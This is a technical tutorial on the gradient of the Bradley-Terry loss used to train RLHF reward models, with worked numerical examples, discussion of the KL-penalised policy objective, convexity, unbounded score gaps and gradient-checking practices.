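# The Gradient of the Bradley-Terry Preference Loss and Its Relation to the Policy Gradient

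## Reward models, preference pairs and the two training stages

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models using human judgements of their responses. A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). It generates a response to a prompt by drawing tokens one after another. A model trained only to continue web text may continue a question with more questions, and for most prompts nobody can write down a formula for a good response. But people can usually tell which of two responses they prefer, and RLHF uses these preferences in two stages. In the reward-modelling stage, developers train a network, the reward model, to give every response a single score, so that preferred responses tend to score higher than rejected ones. In the reinforcement learning stage, they train the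 language model to produce responses that score well.

Both stages use gradients to adjust the network's parameters, which determine its behaviour. The gradient of a function is the list of its partial derivatives, one per parameter, and it points in the direction in which the function rises fastest. Developers lower a loss by taking small steps against its gradient, and raise a reward by taking small steps along the reward's gradient. The gradients of the two stages look similar when written out, but how similar they are depends on exactly what each stage optimises.

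### History

Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, trace the standard model of pairwise comparison to Ernst Zermelo's work on chess in the 1920s. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it independently in 1952. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, wrote that he came to the subject through sensory testing, where no natural measuring scale exists. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, brought the model into deep reinforcement learning. People compared video clips one or two seconds long, and software agents learned Atari games and simulated robot tasks from those choices. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used the same scheme to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. Their labellers preferred the outputs of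 a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes recipes that combine it with fine-tuning on example answers and with reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the result.

### Making a preference record

A language model, usually one already fine-tuned on example answers, generates two responses to a prompt x, and a human labeller picks the one they prefer. The resulting record is a triple (x, y_w, y_l), where y_w is the preferred response (the winner) and y_l is the rejected one (the loser). It does not include how much better y_w was.

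The two responses are drawn from a distribution μ, called here the pair distribution. In the textbook case, described in *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023), both are sampled from the fine-tuned model. Other choices are common. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, Zhao (2026) lists earlier versions of the model, deliberately adversarial generators and human-written alternatives as sources of the rejected response. Zhao also notes that if every rejected response is obviously poor, the data may teach coarse distinctions of format or refusal and nothing about subtle truthfulness.

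Preference datasets can contain more than one pair per prompt. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and collected rankings for some 33,000 training prompts, showing a labeller between four and nine responses at a time. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so each ranking gave between 6 and 36 pairs. Pairs from the same ranking share responses and are strongly correlated. When the team shuffled all the pairs together as separate data points, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, so they kept all the pairs from each prompt in one training batch.

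### From language model to reward model

A language model computes a vector called a hidden state at each position in the text. The last layer converts that vector into one number for every token in the vocabulary. A softmax then converts those numbers into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, so the results are positive and add up to one.

To build a reward model, developers remove this last layer and put in its place a linear layer with a single output. They feed in the prompt and the response together, take the hidden state h at the final token, and compute

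r_φ(x, y) = w · h + b,

where w is a vector of weights and b a constant. The final token is the natural place to read off a score, since in a left-to-right model only the last hidden state depends on the whole response. In the standard recipe, according to *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026), the outputs at all the other tokens simply go to waste. The symbol φ stands for all the reward model's parameters: w and b, and ordinarily the weights of the network underneath as well. Some developers train only part of that network. In *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (2026), for example, the new scoring layer trains in full, while the layers below it change only through a small add-on known as a LoRA adapter.

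At this point r_φ is just a network that outputs a number. What gives the number a meaning is the loss.

### The Bradley-Terry model and its loss

Suppose that each response has a true reward r*(x, y), which nobody observes, and that exp(r*) measures its strength in a contest. The Bradley-Terry model is the assumption that a response wins in proportion to its strength. For two responses a and b to the same prompt,

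P(a preferred to b) = exp(r*(x, a)) / [exp(r*(x, a)) + exp(r*(x, b))].

This is a softmax over two items. Dividing the top and the bottom by exp(r*(x, a)) gives

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / [1 + exp(−(r*(x, a) − r*(x, b)))] = σ(r*(x, a) − r*(x, b)).

The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that maps any real number to a value between 0 and 1. It equals one half at z = 0, and σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z), so the probabilities of the two possible choices add up to one.

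If a has a score of 2.0 and b has a score of 1.0, the difference is 1 and σ(1) = 1/(1 + 0.368) = 0.73, so a labeller picks a about 73 times in 100. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same probability, because only the difference matters. More generally, adding any quantity c(x) that depends only on the prompt to every score for that prompt leaves the preference probabilities unchanged. The zero point of a reward model is therefore arbitrary, and Ouyang and colleagues set it by shifting the scores so that human-written demonstrations averaged zero. The scale does affect the probabilities, since doubling both scores would raise the probability from 0.73 to σ(2) = 0.88.

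To fit r_φ, put it in the place of r* and ask how probable the observed choices are. Write Δ for the reward gap, the score of the preferred response minus the score of the rejected one:

Δ = r_φ(x, y_w) − r_φ(x, y_l).

The reward model gives probability σ(Δ) to the choice that the labeller in fact made. If the N records in a dataset are independent, the probability of all the choices together (the likelihood) is the product σ(Δ_1) × σ(Δ_2) × … × σ(Δ_N). Maximum likelihood estimation selects the φ that makes this product as large as possible. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum without moving the maximum, and flipping the sign turns maximising into minimising. Each record then contributes

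−log σ(r_φ(x, y_w) − r_φ(x, y_l)),

and the average over records is the Bradley-Terry loss,

L(φ) = −E[log σ(r_φ(x, y_w) − r_φ(x, y_l))].

E denotes an expectation, which is an average over possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Here, each outcome consists of a prompt, a pair of responses from μ and a labeller's choice, and a finite dataset gives an estimate of the average. Zhao accurately describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences. Lambert points out that the order of operations matters, because maximising the average of log σ(Δ) is not the same as maximising the average of σ(Δ).

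In the worked example, if the labeller chose the response with score 2.0, the loss is −log 0.73 = 0.31. If the labeller chose the other one, Δ is −1 and the loss is −log 0.27 = 1.31. If the reward model gives both responses the same score, the loss is log 2 = 0.69 whichever one the labeller chose.

The assumption of a single true reward is harder to defend than the choice of the sigmoid. The main rival model, due to Thurstone and Mosteller, uses the normal distribution's curve instead, and Hamilton and colleagues note that the two fitted models are usually very similar. Bradley's review gives a small example of the problem with a single reward, in which two judges compared roast pork from pigs on three diets. Judge 1's choices put the relative worth of the first diet at 0.05, while Judge 2's put it at 0.53. The pooled data showed hardly any preference among the diets, although a test clearly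 showed that the judges disagreed. Training a reward model on many labellers' choices pools them in the same way.

Labellers' choices are also noisy. Ouyang and colleagues found that their labellers agreed 72.6 per cent of the time. If all labellers shared one r* and every pair had the same gap, two of them would agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², where p is the chance of picking the better response, and 72.6 per cent agreement would put p near 0.84 and the gap near 1.6. Real datasets mix easy pairs with near-ties, so this is only a rough estimate of the gap's size. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the error rate approaches zero as the gap grows, but tired or careless people still make errors when the gap is large. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming a 10 per cent chance that the labeller answers at random, which caps the predicted probability of any choice at 95 per cent.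 Zhao treats the model as a local approximation, justified by the simple loss it yields, and that seems about right.

### Training the policy

In the reinforcement learning stage, the language model is called the policy, written π_θ, with parameters θ. The policy produces response y to prompt x with probability π_θ(y|x), which is the product of the probabilities of the tokens in y. With φ held fixed, developers draw a prompt, let the policy generate a response, score the response with r_φ, and adjust θ so that high-scoring responses become more likely.

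Maximising the score alone goes wrong, because r_φ is an estimate and is reliable only on responses like those the labellers compared. A policy that moves far enough will reach text that scores highly through the reward model's errors. The usual remedy is to keep the policy near a fixed reference policy π_ref, normally the fine-tuned model from which it started. The measure of distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

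KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref) = E[log(π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))], with y drawn from π_θ.

It is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. The objective is then to maximise

J(θ) = E[r_φ(x, y)] − β · KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref),

where x comes from a set of prompts, y comes from the policy, the KL term is likewise averaged over prompts, and β > 0 sets the price of moving away. Rafailov and colleagues give a further reason for the penalty: it preserves variety, where pure maximisation could collapse onto a single high-reward answer.

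A small example shows how β sets the trade-off between reward and KL divergence. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, with scores 2.0 and 1.0, and the reference policy produces each half the time. Its expected reward is 1.5 and its KL divergence from itself is zero, so J = 1.5. A policy that produces the better response nine times in ten has an expected reward of 1.9 and a KL divergence of 0.37 from the reference. With β = 0.1, the penalty is 0.04 and J rises to 1.86. With β = 2, the penalty is 0.74 and J falls to 1.16, so the reference policy is the better of the two.

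The reward model's arbitrary zero point does not affect which policy is best, because adding c(x) to every score changes J by the same amount for every policy. The scale of the scores does matter, because β, the weight on the KL divergence, is in the same units as the score.

Implementations work token by token. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the reward model usually gives one score at the end of the response, while the KL penalty applies at each token and equals β times the difference between the two policies' log-probabilities.

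The responses in J are sampled from π_θ, so changing θ changes which responses enter the average. The Bradley-Terry loss is ordinarily computed on preference records that have already been collected and do not change with φ. Developers also cannot differentiate through the generated text, because tokens are discrete. They instead use the policy gradient, an expression for the gradient of expected reward that needs only samples and their scores.

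### Two networks, two sets of parameters

The two stages ordinarily update different networks. Ouyang and colleagues used reward models of 6 billion parameters for all their policies, which had up to 175 billion, partly to save computation and partly because training a reward model at 175 billion could be unstable. The reward model may also come from other developers. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a recipe for an openly released language model, takes its scores from an existing open reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B. Its reinforcement learning stage used only the prompts from a public preference dataset, not the responses or labels, so the project trained a policy with RLHF without computing a reward-model gradient.

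The notation in the literature can make this hard to see. Ouyang and colleagues use θ for the reward model and φ for the policy, and Lambert also uses θ for the reward model. Here φ denotes the reward model's parameters and θ the policy's, except where one network serves as both. Rafailov and colleagues showed how to treat a policy as its own reward model by computing the score from its log-probabilities, in which case θ also appears in the Bradley-Terry loss.

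Even when the policy and the reward model are separate networks, the policy can affect the reward model's training data. In the system of Christiano and colleagues, people compared clips of the policy's recent behaviour, so each change to the policy altered the pairs used to train the reward model next. Ouyang and colleagues also collected some comparisons from partly trained policies, though most came from the supervised models.

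The gradient of L has one entry for each component of φ, and the gradient of J has one for each component of θ. Since the first has 6 billion entries and the second has 175 billion, we can't subtract them or measure the angle between them. We can only compare their form, meaning which pairs of responses enter each average and how much weight each pair receives.

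## Differentiating the loss for one preference pair

A short calculation on a single record (x, y_w, y_l) gives the weight that a pair receives in the gradient of the Bradley-Terry loss. One record is enough because the gradient of an average over fixed records is the average of their gradients.

### The chain rule, a line at a time

The loss on a record is −log σ(Δ), and φ affects it only through the reward gap Δ. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss with respect to φ is the derivative of the loss with respect to Δ times the gradient of Δ with respect to φ.

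The calculation needs the derivative of the sigmoid. Since σ(z) = (1 + e^(−z))^(−1),

σ′(z) = e^(−z) / (1 + e^(−z))² = σ(z)(1 − σ(z)),

where the last step uses e^(−z)/(1 + e^(−z)) = 1 − σ(z). The derivative of log u is 1/u, so

d/dΔ [−log σ(Δ)] = −σ′(Δ)/σ(Δ) = −(1 − σ(Δ)).

The gap is the difference between two scores from the same network, so

∇_φ Δ = ∇_φ r_φ(x, y_w) − ∇_φ r_φ(x, y_l).

Multiplying these together gives the gradient for one pair:

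∇_φ [−log σ(Δ)] = −(1 − σ(Δ)) · (∇_φ r_φ(x, y_w) − ∇_φ r_φ(x, y_l)).

The factor 1 − σ(Δ), the error weight, is the probability that the reward model gives to the choice the labeller did not make. This single number scales the whole update. The bracket is a vector with one entry per parameter. Its term ∇_φ r_φ(x, y_w) is the direction that raises the preferred response's score fastest, and subtracting ∇_φ r_φ(x, y_l) adds the direction that lowers the rejected response's score fastest. The bracket's length varies from pair to pair, so equally misranked pairs can produce updates of different sizes. *When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai and colleagues, 2026) traces this effect to the distance between the two responses' hidden states.

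Gradient descent subtracts the gradient, which cancels the minus sign. A small step of size η therefore changes the gap by about η(1 − σ(Δ)) times the squared length of the bracket, which is never negative. Because both scores depend on the same parameters φ, a step can raise both or lower both, as long as the preferred response's score rises relative to the other's.

### How the error weight depends on the gap

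| Reward gap Δ | Probability of the observed choice, σ(Δ) | Error weight, 1 − σ(Δ) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.018 | 0.982 | 4.018 |
| −2 | 0.119 | 0.881 | 2.127 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.693 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.119 | 0.127 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.018 |

The weight falls as Δ rises. It is close to 1 when the reward model scores the rejected response far above the preferred one, and close to 0 when it scores the preferred response far higher.

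Over all pairs, the weight is largest for bad misrankings, where it is about twice the 0.5 of a tie. A common mistake is to say that it peaks at pairs with similar scores. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, derives the correct gradient but then comments that it is largest for such pairs, which is true only among correctly ranked pairs, where Δ cannot go below zero. Zhao, discussing a policy that serves as its own reward model, correctly says that the multiplier is large when the policy under-ranks the winner.

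The mistake may come from confusing the error weight with σ(Δ)(1 − σ(Δ)), which does peak at Δ = 0. That would be the weight if developers maximised the average probability of the observed choices instead of the average log probability. At Δ = −4 the weight would then be 0.018 instead of 0.982, so the worst errors would go almost uncorrected. Squared error has a similar defect. Roitman derives its gradient for yes-or-no predictions and regards the damping at extreme probabilities as a protection against overconfidence, but the same formula gives a weight of only 0.035 at Δ = −4.

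The error weight also never exceeds 1. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) uses the equivalent statement that the loss is 1-Lipschitz in the score difference, meaning that the loss never changes by more than Δ does. This limits the influence of the label, but the whole gradient can still be long because the bracket can be long.

Badly misranked pairs may not deserve the most weight. *Reward-Weighted Preference Optimization for Selective Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (2026) gives an example with two pairs. The model assigns the correct choice a probability of 50 per cent in the first pair and 8 per cent in the second, so the error weights are 0.50 and 0.92. But the true rewards differ greatly in the first pair and hardly at all in the second, so the larger weight goes to the pair where correcting the ranking gains less reward. The objection is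 fair for optimisation problems in which a program can compute the true reward, but ordinary preference records do not include that information.

Some labellers report how strongly they prefer a response. Lambert describes how Llama 2's developers used this information by subtracting a margin m from Δ inside the loss. In his example, the responses are rated 5 and 2, so m = 3. At Δ = 2, the weight is then 1 − σ(−1) = 0.731, compared with 0.119 for the plain loss. The Llama 3 team dropped the margin after seeing diminishing improvements.

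Labelling mistakes are a stronger reason for caution. Suppose the reward model correctly puts one response 4 ahead, and a tired labeller clicks on the other. The record then has Δ = −4 and receives a weight of 0.982, as if the reward model had made the error. The 10 per cent chance of a random answer that Christiano and colleagues assumed softens this. Under their assumption the probability of the observed choice is 0.9σ(Δ) + 0.05, and differentiating its negative logarithm gives a weight of

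0.9σ(Δ)(1 − σ(Δ)) / (0.9σ(Δ) + 0.05),

which is 0.24 at Δ = −4. The price is a weaker correction when the labeller was right.

### A worked example with a linear reward

Take a reward r = w · h with two weights, and hold the hidden states h fixed so that w is the only thing to train. Let

w = (0.5, −0.2), h_w = (1, 2), h_l = (2, 1).

The preferred response scores 0.5 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.1, and the rejected one scores 0.5 × 2 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.8. The reward model ranks the rejected response higher, with Δ = −0.7. Then σ(−0.7) = 0.332, so the error weight is 0.668 and the loss is −log 0.332 = 1.103.

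For a linear reward, the gradient of a score with respect to w is simply h. The bracket is therefore h_w − h_l = (−1, 1), and the gradient of the loss is

−0.668 × (−1, 1) = (0.668, −0.668).

A step of size 0.5 against this gradient moves w to

(0.5 − 0.334, −0.2 + 0.334) = (0.166, 0.134).

After one step, the preferred response scores 0.434 and the rejected one 0.466. The gap has moved from −0.7 to −0.032, and the loss has fallen from 1.103 to 0.709. The pair is still misranked, but only slightly. A step of the same size in the wrong direction would have widened the gap to −1.368 and raised the loss to 1.595.

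The calculation uses the pair only through the vector h_w − h_l, so training w is ordinary logistic regression on difference vectors, with every label equal to 1 and no intercept. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) credits Böckenholt (1988) with treating the Bradley-Terry model as a special logistic regression. It also warns that theorems about logistic regression with deep networks do not carry over directly, because a reward model must pass both responses through one network.

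### The constant that cancels

A quantity c(x) added to every score for a prompt cancels in Δ, so preference data cannot determine it. For example, the constant b in the scoring layer adds equally to both scores. The derivative of each score with respect to b is 1, so the entry for b in the bracket is 1 − 1 = 0, and training on this loss alone leaves b at its initial value. In a full network, the level of the scores for a prompt still drifts as training on other pairs changes the shared parameters, but no term in the loss drives it toward a particular value.

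This causes trouble for developers who combine several reward models. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, studied such ensembles as a defence against policies that exploit one model's errors. Conservative ways of combining the scores include taking the minimum or the median. If one model's scores for a prompt happen to sit 5 points above the others', the minimum will ignore that model whatever it has learned about the responses. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore add a penalty

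η · (r_φ(x, y_w) + r_φ(x, y_l))²,

where η is here a small positive coefficient. The penalty depends on the sum of the two scores and the Bradley-Terry loss on their difference, so centring the scores need not disturb the gap. (Their formula attaches the penalty with a plus sign to a log-likelihood, which one maximises. The plus sign is right only when one adds the penalty to a loss.) In the worked example the scores sum to 0.9, and with η = 0.01 the derivative with respect to b becomes 0.01 × 2 × 0.9 × 2 = 0.036, so training now lowers b. Eisenstein and colleagues note that reward models trained on labels for single responses, such as toxicity ratings, do not need this correction.

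### Convex in the gap, but not in a network's parameters

Differentiating −(1 − σ(Δ)) once more gives the second derivative of the loss:

d²/dΔ² [−log σ(Δ)] = σ(Δ)(1 − σ(Δ)).

The second derivative is positive for every Δ, so the loss is a convex function of the gap, with no separate valleys. The curvature is greatest at Δ = 0, where it is 0.25, and falls to 0.105 at Δ = ±2 and 0.018 at Δ = ±4. In the worked example Δ is a linear function of w, so the loss is also convex in w.

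A network's scores are not linear in its parameters, and convexity is then lost. Differentiating the pair's gradient with respect to φ gives

σ(Δ)(1 − σ(Δ)) ∇_φΔ (∇_φΔ)ᵀ − (1 − σ(Δ)) ∇²_φ Δ.

The term with the outer product ∇_φΔ (∇_φΔ)ᵀ is positive semidefinite. But ∇²_φ Δ, the matrix of second derivatives of the gap, can have eigenvalues of either sign. It is multiplied by the error weight, which is largest for badly misranked pairs.

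Suppose the gap is the product Δ = uv, as in a two-layer network with one unit per layer. At (u, v) = (1, 1) and (−1, −1), the gap is 1 and the loss is 0.313. At their midpoint, (0, 0), the gap is 0 and the loss is 0.693. A convex function cannot be higher at the midpoint than at both ends, so the loss is not convex in (u, v). The gradient at (0, 0) is also zero, although the error weight there is 0.5 and the loss falls toward both (1, 1) and (−1, −1). A zero gradient therefore does not prove that a reward model has fitted its data.

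### Why the gaps can grow without limit

The error weight approaches zero as Δ grows but never reaches it, so increasing Δ for a correctly ranked pair always lowers its loss a little further. The training data are called separable if some w ranks every pair correctly. Doubling such a w doubles every gap and lowers every loss. This remains true however many times w is doubled, so no finite w minimizes the loss.

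Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, analyzed gradient descent in this situation. They studied logistic regression with no intercept, which matches the linear reward when the inputs are difference vectors. With a small enough fixed step size, the loss tends to zero and every gap tends to infinity, but the length of w grows only like the logarithm of the number of steps t, and the loss falls like 1/t. The worked example follows this pattern, with the gap reaching about 4.6 after 100 steps of size 0.5 on its single pair, 6.9 after 1,000 and 9.2 after 10,000.

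Soudry and colleagues also proved that the direction of w converges to the one that separates the data by the widest margin, so further training can improve a classifier even after it ranks every training example correctly. The growing scale is still a problem for a reward model, because doubling every score changes the best policy in the same way as halving β.

The theorem covers linear scores on fixed features, but a reward model ordinarily trains the features too, so it can widen its score gaps by lengthening the hidden states as well as w. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, found that Bradley-Terry training makes the lengths of the hidden states vary excessively. They identify this as the main source of over-optimisation, in which accuracy rises on familiar data but falls on new prompts or on responses from other language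 models. Their remedy restrains extreme scores by penalising the sum of the rewards in each batch when it departs from zero. In reinforcement learning with 8-billion-parameter reward models, it cut response length on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark by 40 per cent and added 7 per cent to the win rate. This suggests that unrestrained scores are a practical problem, although it does not show that separability alone produces them.

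One simpler restraint is a single pass over the data, which Lambert describes as the most common practice for avoiding overfitting. Another is label smoothing, a baseline in Xie and colleagues' experiments, which replaces the certain label with a probability such as 0.95. The derivative with respect to Δ then becomes −(0.95 − σ(Δ)), which is zero at σ(Δ) = 0.95, or a gap of 2.94, and gradient descent narrows any larger gap.

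### Computing the gradient and checking it

Developers write only the loss, and automatic differentiation software applies the chain rule. The usual one-line implementation scores both responses, subtracts the rejected response's score from the preferred response's score, applies the log-sigmoid function, averages over the batch and changes the sign.

Use the library's log-sigmoid function, and do not take the logarithm of a sigmoid. At Δ = −100, computing σ(Δ) directly requires e^100, which is too large for a 32-bit number. The computer records infinity, the sigmoid becomes 0 and the loss becomes infinite, when the correct value is 100. A stable version computes

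−log σ(Δ) = max(−Δ, 0) + log(1 + e^(−|Δ|)),

in which the exponential never exceeds 1. Anyone coding the error weight by hand should likewise compute it as σ(−Δ), because 1 − σ(20) rounds to exactly zero in 32-bit arithmetic.

The same weights must score both responses, and gradients must flow through both scores. If a programmer accidentally blocks the gradient through the rejected response, the loss value stays correct, but each step only raises the preferred response's score. This error shows up in the loss's gradient with respect to the constant b, which should be zero up to rounding when there is no centring penalty. In the worked example, the faulty code would return −0.668.

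A finite-difference check tests the whole gradient against the definition of a derivative. For each parameter, we compute the loss with the parameter raised by a small ε and again with it lowered by ε from its original value, then subtract the second loss from the first and divide by 2ε. In the worked example, setting the first weight to 0.501 and then to 0.499 gives losses of 1.103854 and 1.102518. Their difference divided by 0.002 is 0.668, which matches the first entry of the gradient. For a network with billions of parameters, it takes less computation to move all of them along a random direction and compare the loss's rate of change with the gradient's component in that direction.

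The check needs high precision. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in training, both of those losses round to 1.1016, so the estimate is zero. The check also requires dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, to be off. Otherwise, the two losses will differ by chance. Hugging Face's reward-model trainer, documented in *Reward Modeling*, disables dropout by default.

A finite-difference check cannot catch a loss that is itself backwards, since it would confirm the gradient of the wrong function. For that, developers watch the training logs. Hugging Face's trainer records the loss, the average gap between chosen and rejected responses (the margin), the share of pairs in which the chosen response scores higher (the accuracy) and the length of the gradient. Lambert likewise advises watching whether the margin grows. An untrained scoring layer ranks pairs more or less at random,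 so accuracy starts near one half and the loss near 0.69 or somewhat above it. What happens next depends on the fault:

| Fault | Training loss | Logged margin | Accuracy on hand-checked pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Falls | Grows, positive | Above one half |
| Loss uses rejected minus chosen | Falls | Grows, negative | Below one half |
| Optimiser steps along the gradient | Rises | Grows, negative | Below one half |
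| Dataset has chosen and rejected swapped | Falls | Grows, positive | Below one half |

Swapped labels are the hardest fault to notice because the reward model learns the reversed preferences correctly, so every logged metric looks normal. The fault can be detected only by testing the model on pairs whose labels someone has read and confirmed. If only some of the labels are swapped at random, the signal weakens. When half are swapped, the signal disappears and the loss on new pairs cannot fall below 0.69.

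## Writing the gradient as an average over sampled pairs

A single preference record is weak evidence about how the scores should change, because another labeller might have picked the other response. Averaging over many records gives a simpler gradient, in which each pair's weight depends on how far the reward model's predicted preference probability is from the true one.

### What varies from record to record

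Three things are random: the prompt x, the pair of responses (a, b) drawn from μ for that prompt, and the label, meaning which of the two the labeller picks. The label is random because labellers differ from one another and because each labeller is inconsistent. Ouyang and colleagues split their labellers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models correctly predicted 69.6 per cent of the remaining group's choices and 72.4 per cent of the choices made by labellers they had trained on, so it mattered only a little whose choices went into the average.

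The Bradley-Terry loss is an expectation over all three. With r_φ(a) short for r_φ(x, a),

L(φ) = E_x E_(a,b)∼μ E_label [−log σ(r_φ(y_w) − r_φ(y_l))].

Developers cannot compute this expectation, so they minimise the average loss over their N records. *PILAF* (Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2025) describes this dataset average as an approximation to the expected loss. For any φ chosen without looking at the data, the dataset average equals L(φ) on average over all datasets that could have been sampled.

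The same holds for the gradients. For a given prompt, the expected loss is a weighted sum over pairs,

Σ μ(a, b) × (expected loss on the pair),

and when the data are already fixed, the weights μ(a, b) do not depend on φ. The gradient of the sum is then the sum of the gradients with the same weights. If one network both scored the responses and generated them, the weights would change with φ, and the product rule would add another term.

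A minibatch is a small random sample of records, and its average gradient is an unbiased estimate of the gradient over the whole dataset. During the first pass through the data, it is also an unbiased estimate of ∇_φ L, because φ does not yet depend on the records in the batch. On a second pass, φ depends on those records, so the estimate is unbiased only for the gradient of the loss on the dataset. This may help explain why developers often stop after one pass.

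### Averaging out the label

Let Y be 1 if the labeller picks a and 0 if the labeller picks b. Write Δr_φ for r_φ(a) − r_φ(b), and Δr* for the same difference in true rewards. Unlike Δ, these gaps do not depend on the label. The gradient for one pair is

−(1 − σ(Δr_φ)) (∇_φ r_φ(a) − ∇_φ r_φ(b)) if the labeller picks a, and

σ(Δr_φ) (∇_φ r_φ(a) − ∇_φ r_φ(b)) if the labeller picks b.

One expression covers both cases:

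−(Y − σ(Δr_φ)) (∇_φ r_φ(a) − ∇_φ r_φ(b)).

For a given pair, only Y is random. Under the Bradley-Terry model its mean is σ(Δr*), so averaging over the label and then over prompts and pairs gives

∇_φ L = −E[(σ(Δr*) − σ(Δr_φ)) (∇_φ r_φ(a) − ∇_φ r_φ(b))].

This is the population gradient. Feng and colleagues prove it for a loss that also weights each prompt by w(x), and setting w(x) = 1 gives the form here. The error weight, which depended on a single label, is now the true preference probability minus the predicted one.

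Suppose the true gap is 1 and the reward model currently gives both responses the same score. The true probability that the labeller picks a is 0.73 and the predicted probability is 0.5, so the average coefficient on the gradient difference is −0.23. A single record gives −0.5 when the labeller picks a and +0.5 when the labeller picks b, with a standard deviation of 0.44. About one record in four therefore pushes the scores the wrong way. Averaging 64 independent records of this kind cuts the standard deviation to 0.055, so the direction is clear.

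μ may treat the two positions in a pair differently, for instance by drawing a from the current model and b from an earlier one. Swapping a and b reverses the sign of both brackets in the population gradient and leaves their product unchanged. Feng and colleagues therefore replace μ with its average over the two orders,

μ̄(a, b) = ½ [μ(a, b) + μ(b, a)],

which gives the same gradient. The swap is legitimate only if the labeller's choice does not depend on which response appears first. Some people do favour the response on the left, and developers can reduce the problem by randomising the display order.

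Feng and colleagues also give a version for any differentiable model of the preference probability. If P is the true probability that a beats b and P_φ is the predicted one, the gradient is

−E[(P − P_φ) ∇_φ P_φ / (P_φ(1 − P_φ))].

For the sigmoid, ∇_φ P_φ contains the factor P_φ(1 − P_φ), which cancels the denominator. For the normal curve of Thurstone and Mosteller, this cancellation does not occur, and pairs with large predicted gaps get extra weight. The general version does not require the true preferences to follow the Bradley-Terry model.

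### Where the average gradient is zero

If r_φ(x, y) = r*(x, y) + c(x), the predicted and true probabilities agree on every pair, so every term in the expectation is zero, whatever μ is. Individual records still have non-zero gradients. For example, with a true gap of 1 and a perfect reward model, 73 per cent of labels push the gap up with weight 0.27 and 27 per cent push it down with weight 0.73, so the two effects cancel.

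If one response's true reward is 4 higher than the other's and the model has learned this gap, a surprising label for the lower-reward response receives a weight of 0.982. Under the Bradley-Terry model, only 1.8 per cent of labels go that way, and the smaller gradients from the other labels cancel theirs on average. If careless labellers pick the worse response 5 per cent of the time, the average gradient is zero at a learned gap of 2.94 instead of 4.

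The balance also depends on seeing both outcomes in the right proportions, but most datasets contain only one label per pair. In *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out that the expected loss weights the two possible labels by p and 1 − p, while a record with one label weights them by 1 and 0. A network flexible enough to fit each record separately will therefore keep widening the reward gaps, even though the expected loss is minimized at a finite gap. Labelling each pair many times would help but is expensive. Lin and colleagues calculate that estimating p to within 10 percentage points takes 28 to 97 labels per pair when p is between 0.3 and 0.7, depending on the confidence required.

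### What the pair distribution changes when the model holds

For one pair, the expected loss over the label is

−p* log p − (1 − p*) log(1 − p),

where p* is the true probability and p the predicted one. It is smallest at p = p*. If the Bradley-Terry model holds and the network can represent r*, a single setting of φ reaches this minimum on every pair at once. Changing μ changes how much each pair counts, but no reweighting can move a minimum that all the pairs share.

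That minimum determines the scores only if the comparisons connect the responses. If there are four responses and μ pairs only A with B and C with D, every response appears in the data, but we can add 10 to the scores of both A and B without changing the predicted probability for either pair. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu et al., 2023) states the condition using a graph with a node for each response and an edge for each compared pair. If the graph is connected, the comparisons determine all the scores for the prompt up to one shared constant.

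μ also affects how training proceeds and how noisy the result is. Common pairs contribute most to each step, so a model that stops after one pass has learned them best. For a linear reward on fixed features, Zhu and colleagues bounded the estimation error in a norm that weights each direction by how much the compared responses differ along it. With n comparisons and d features, the bound shrinks roughly like √(d/n). It gives no control over a direction along which compared responses never differ.

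Even a large dataset may not help if some responses rarely appear in it. Zhu and colleagues constructed a case with four possible responses in which choosing the response with the highest fitted reward loses at least 0.1 in expected reward, however many comparisons there are. If the choice is based on a cautious lower estimate of each reward instead, the loss shrinks like 1/√n. They regard this as a theoretical reason for the penalty that keeps a policy near its reference policy.

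Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, quantify the damage when a policy produces responses that were rare in the reward model's training data. They assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and bound the error in the policy's expected reward by

√(1 + χ²) × (root-mean-square reward error on the training distribution),

where χ² measures how far the policy's distribution is from the training distribution. Suppose that one response made up 99 per cent of the training data and another 1 per cent, and that the policy now produces each half the time. The multiplier is

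√(0.5²/0.99 + 0.5²/0.01) = 5.0,

so a root-mean-square error of 0.1 in training allows an error of 0.5 in the policy's expected reward. The bound is nearly exact in the worst case, where the reward model is right about the common response and wrong by 1 about the rare one. If the policy produces something that never occurred in training, there is no finite bound at all.

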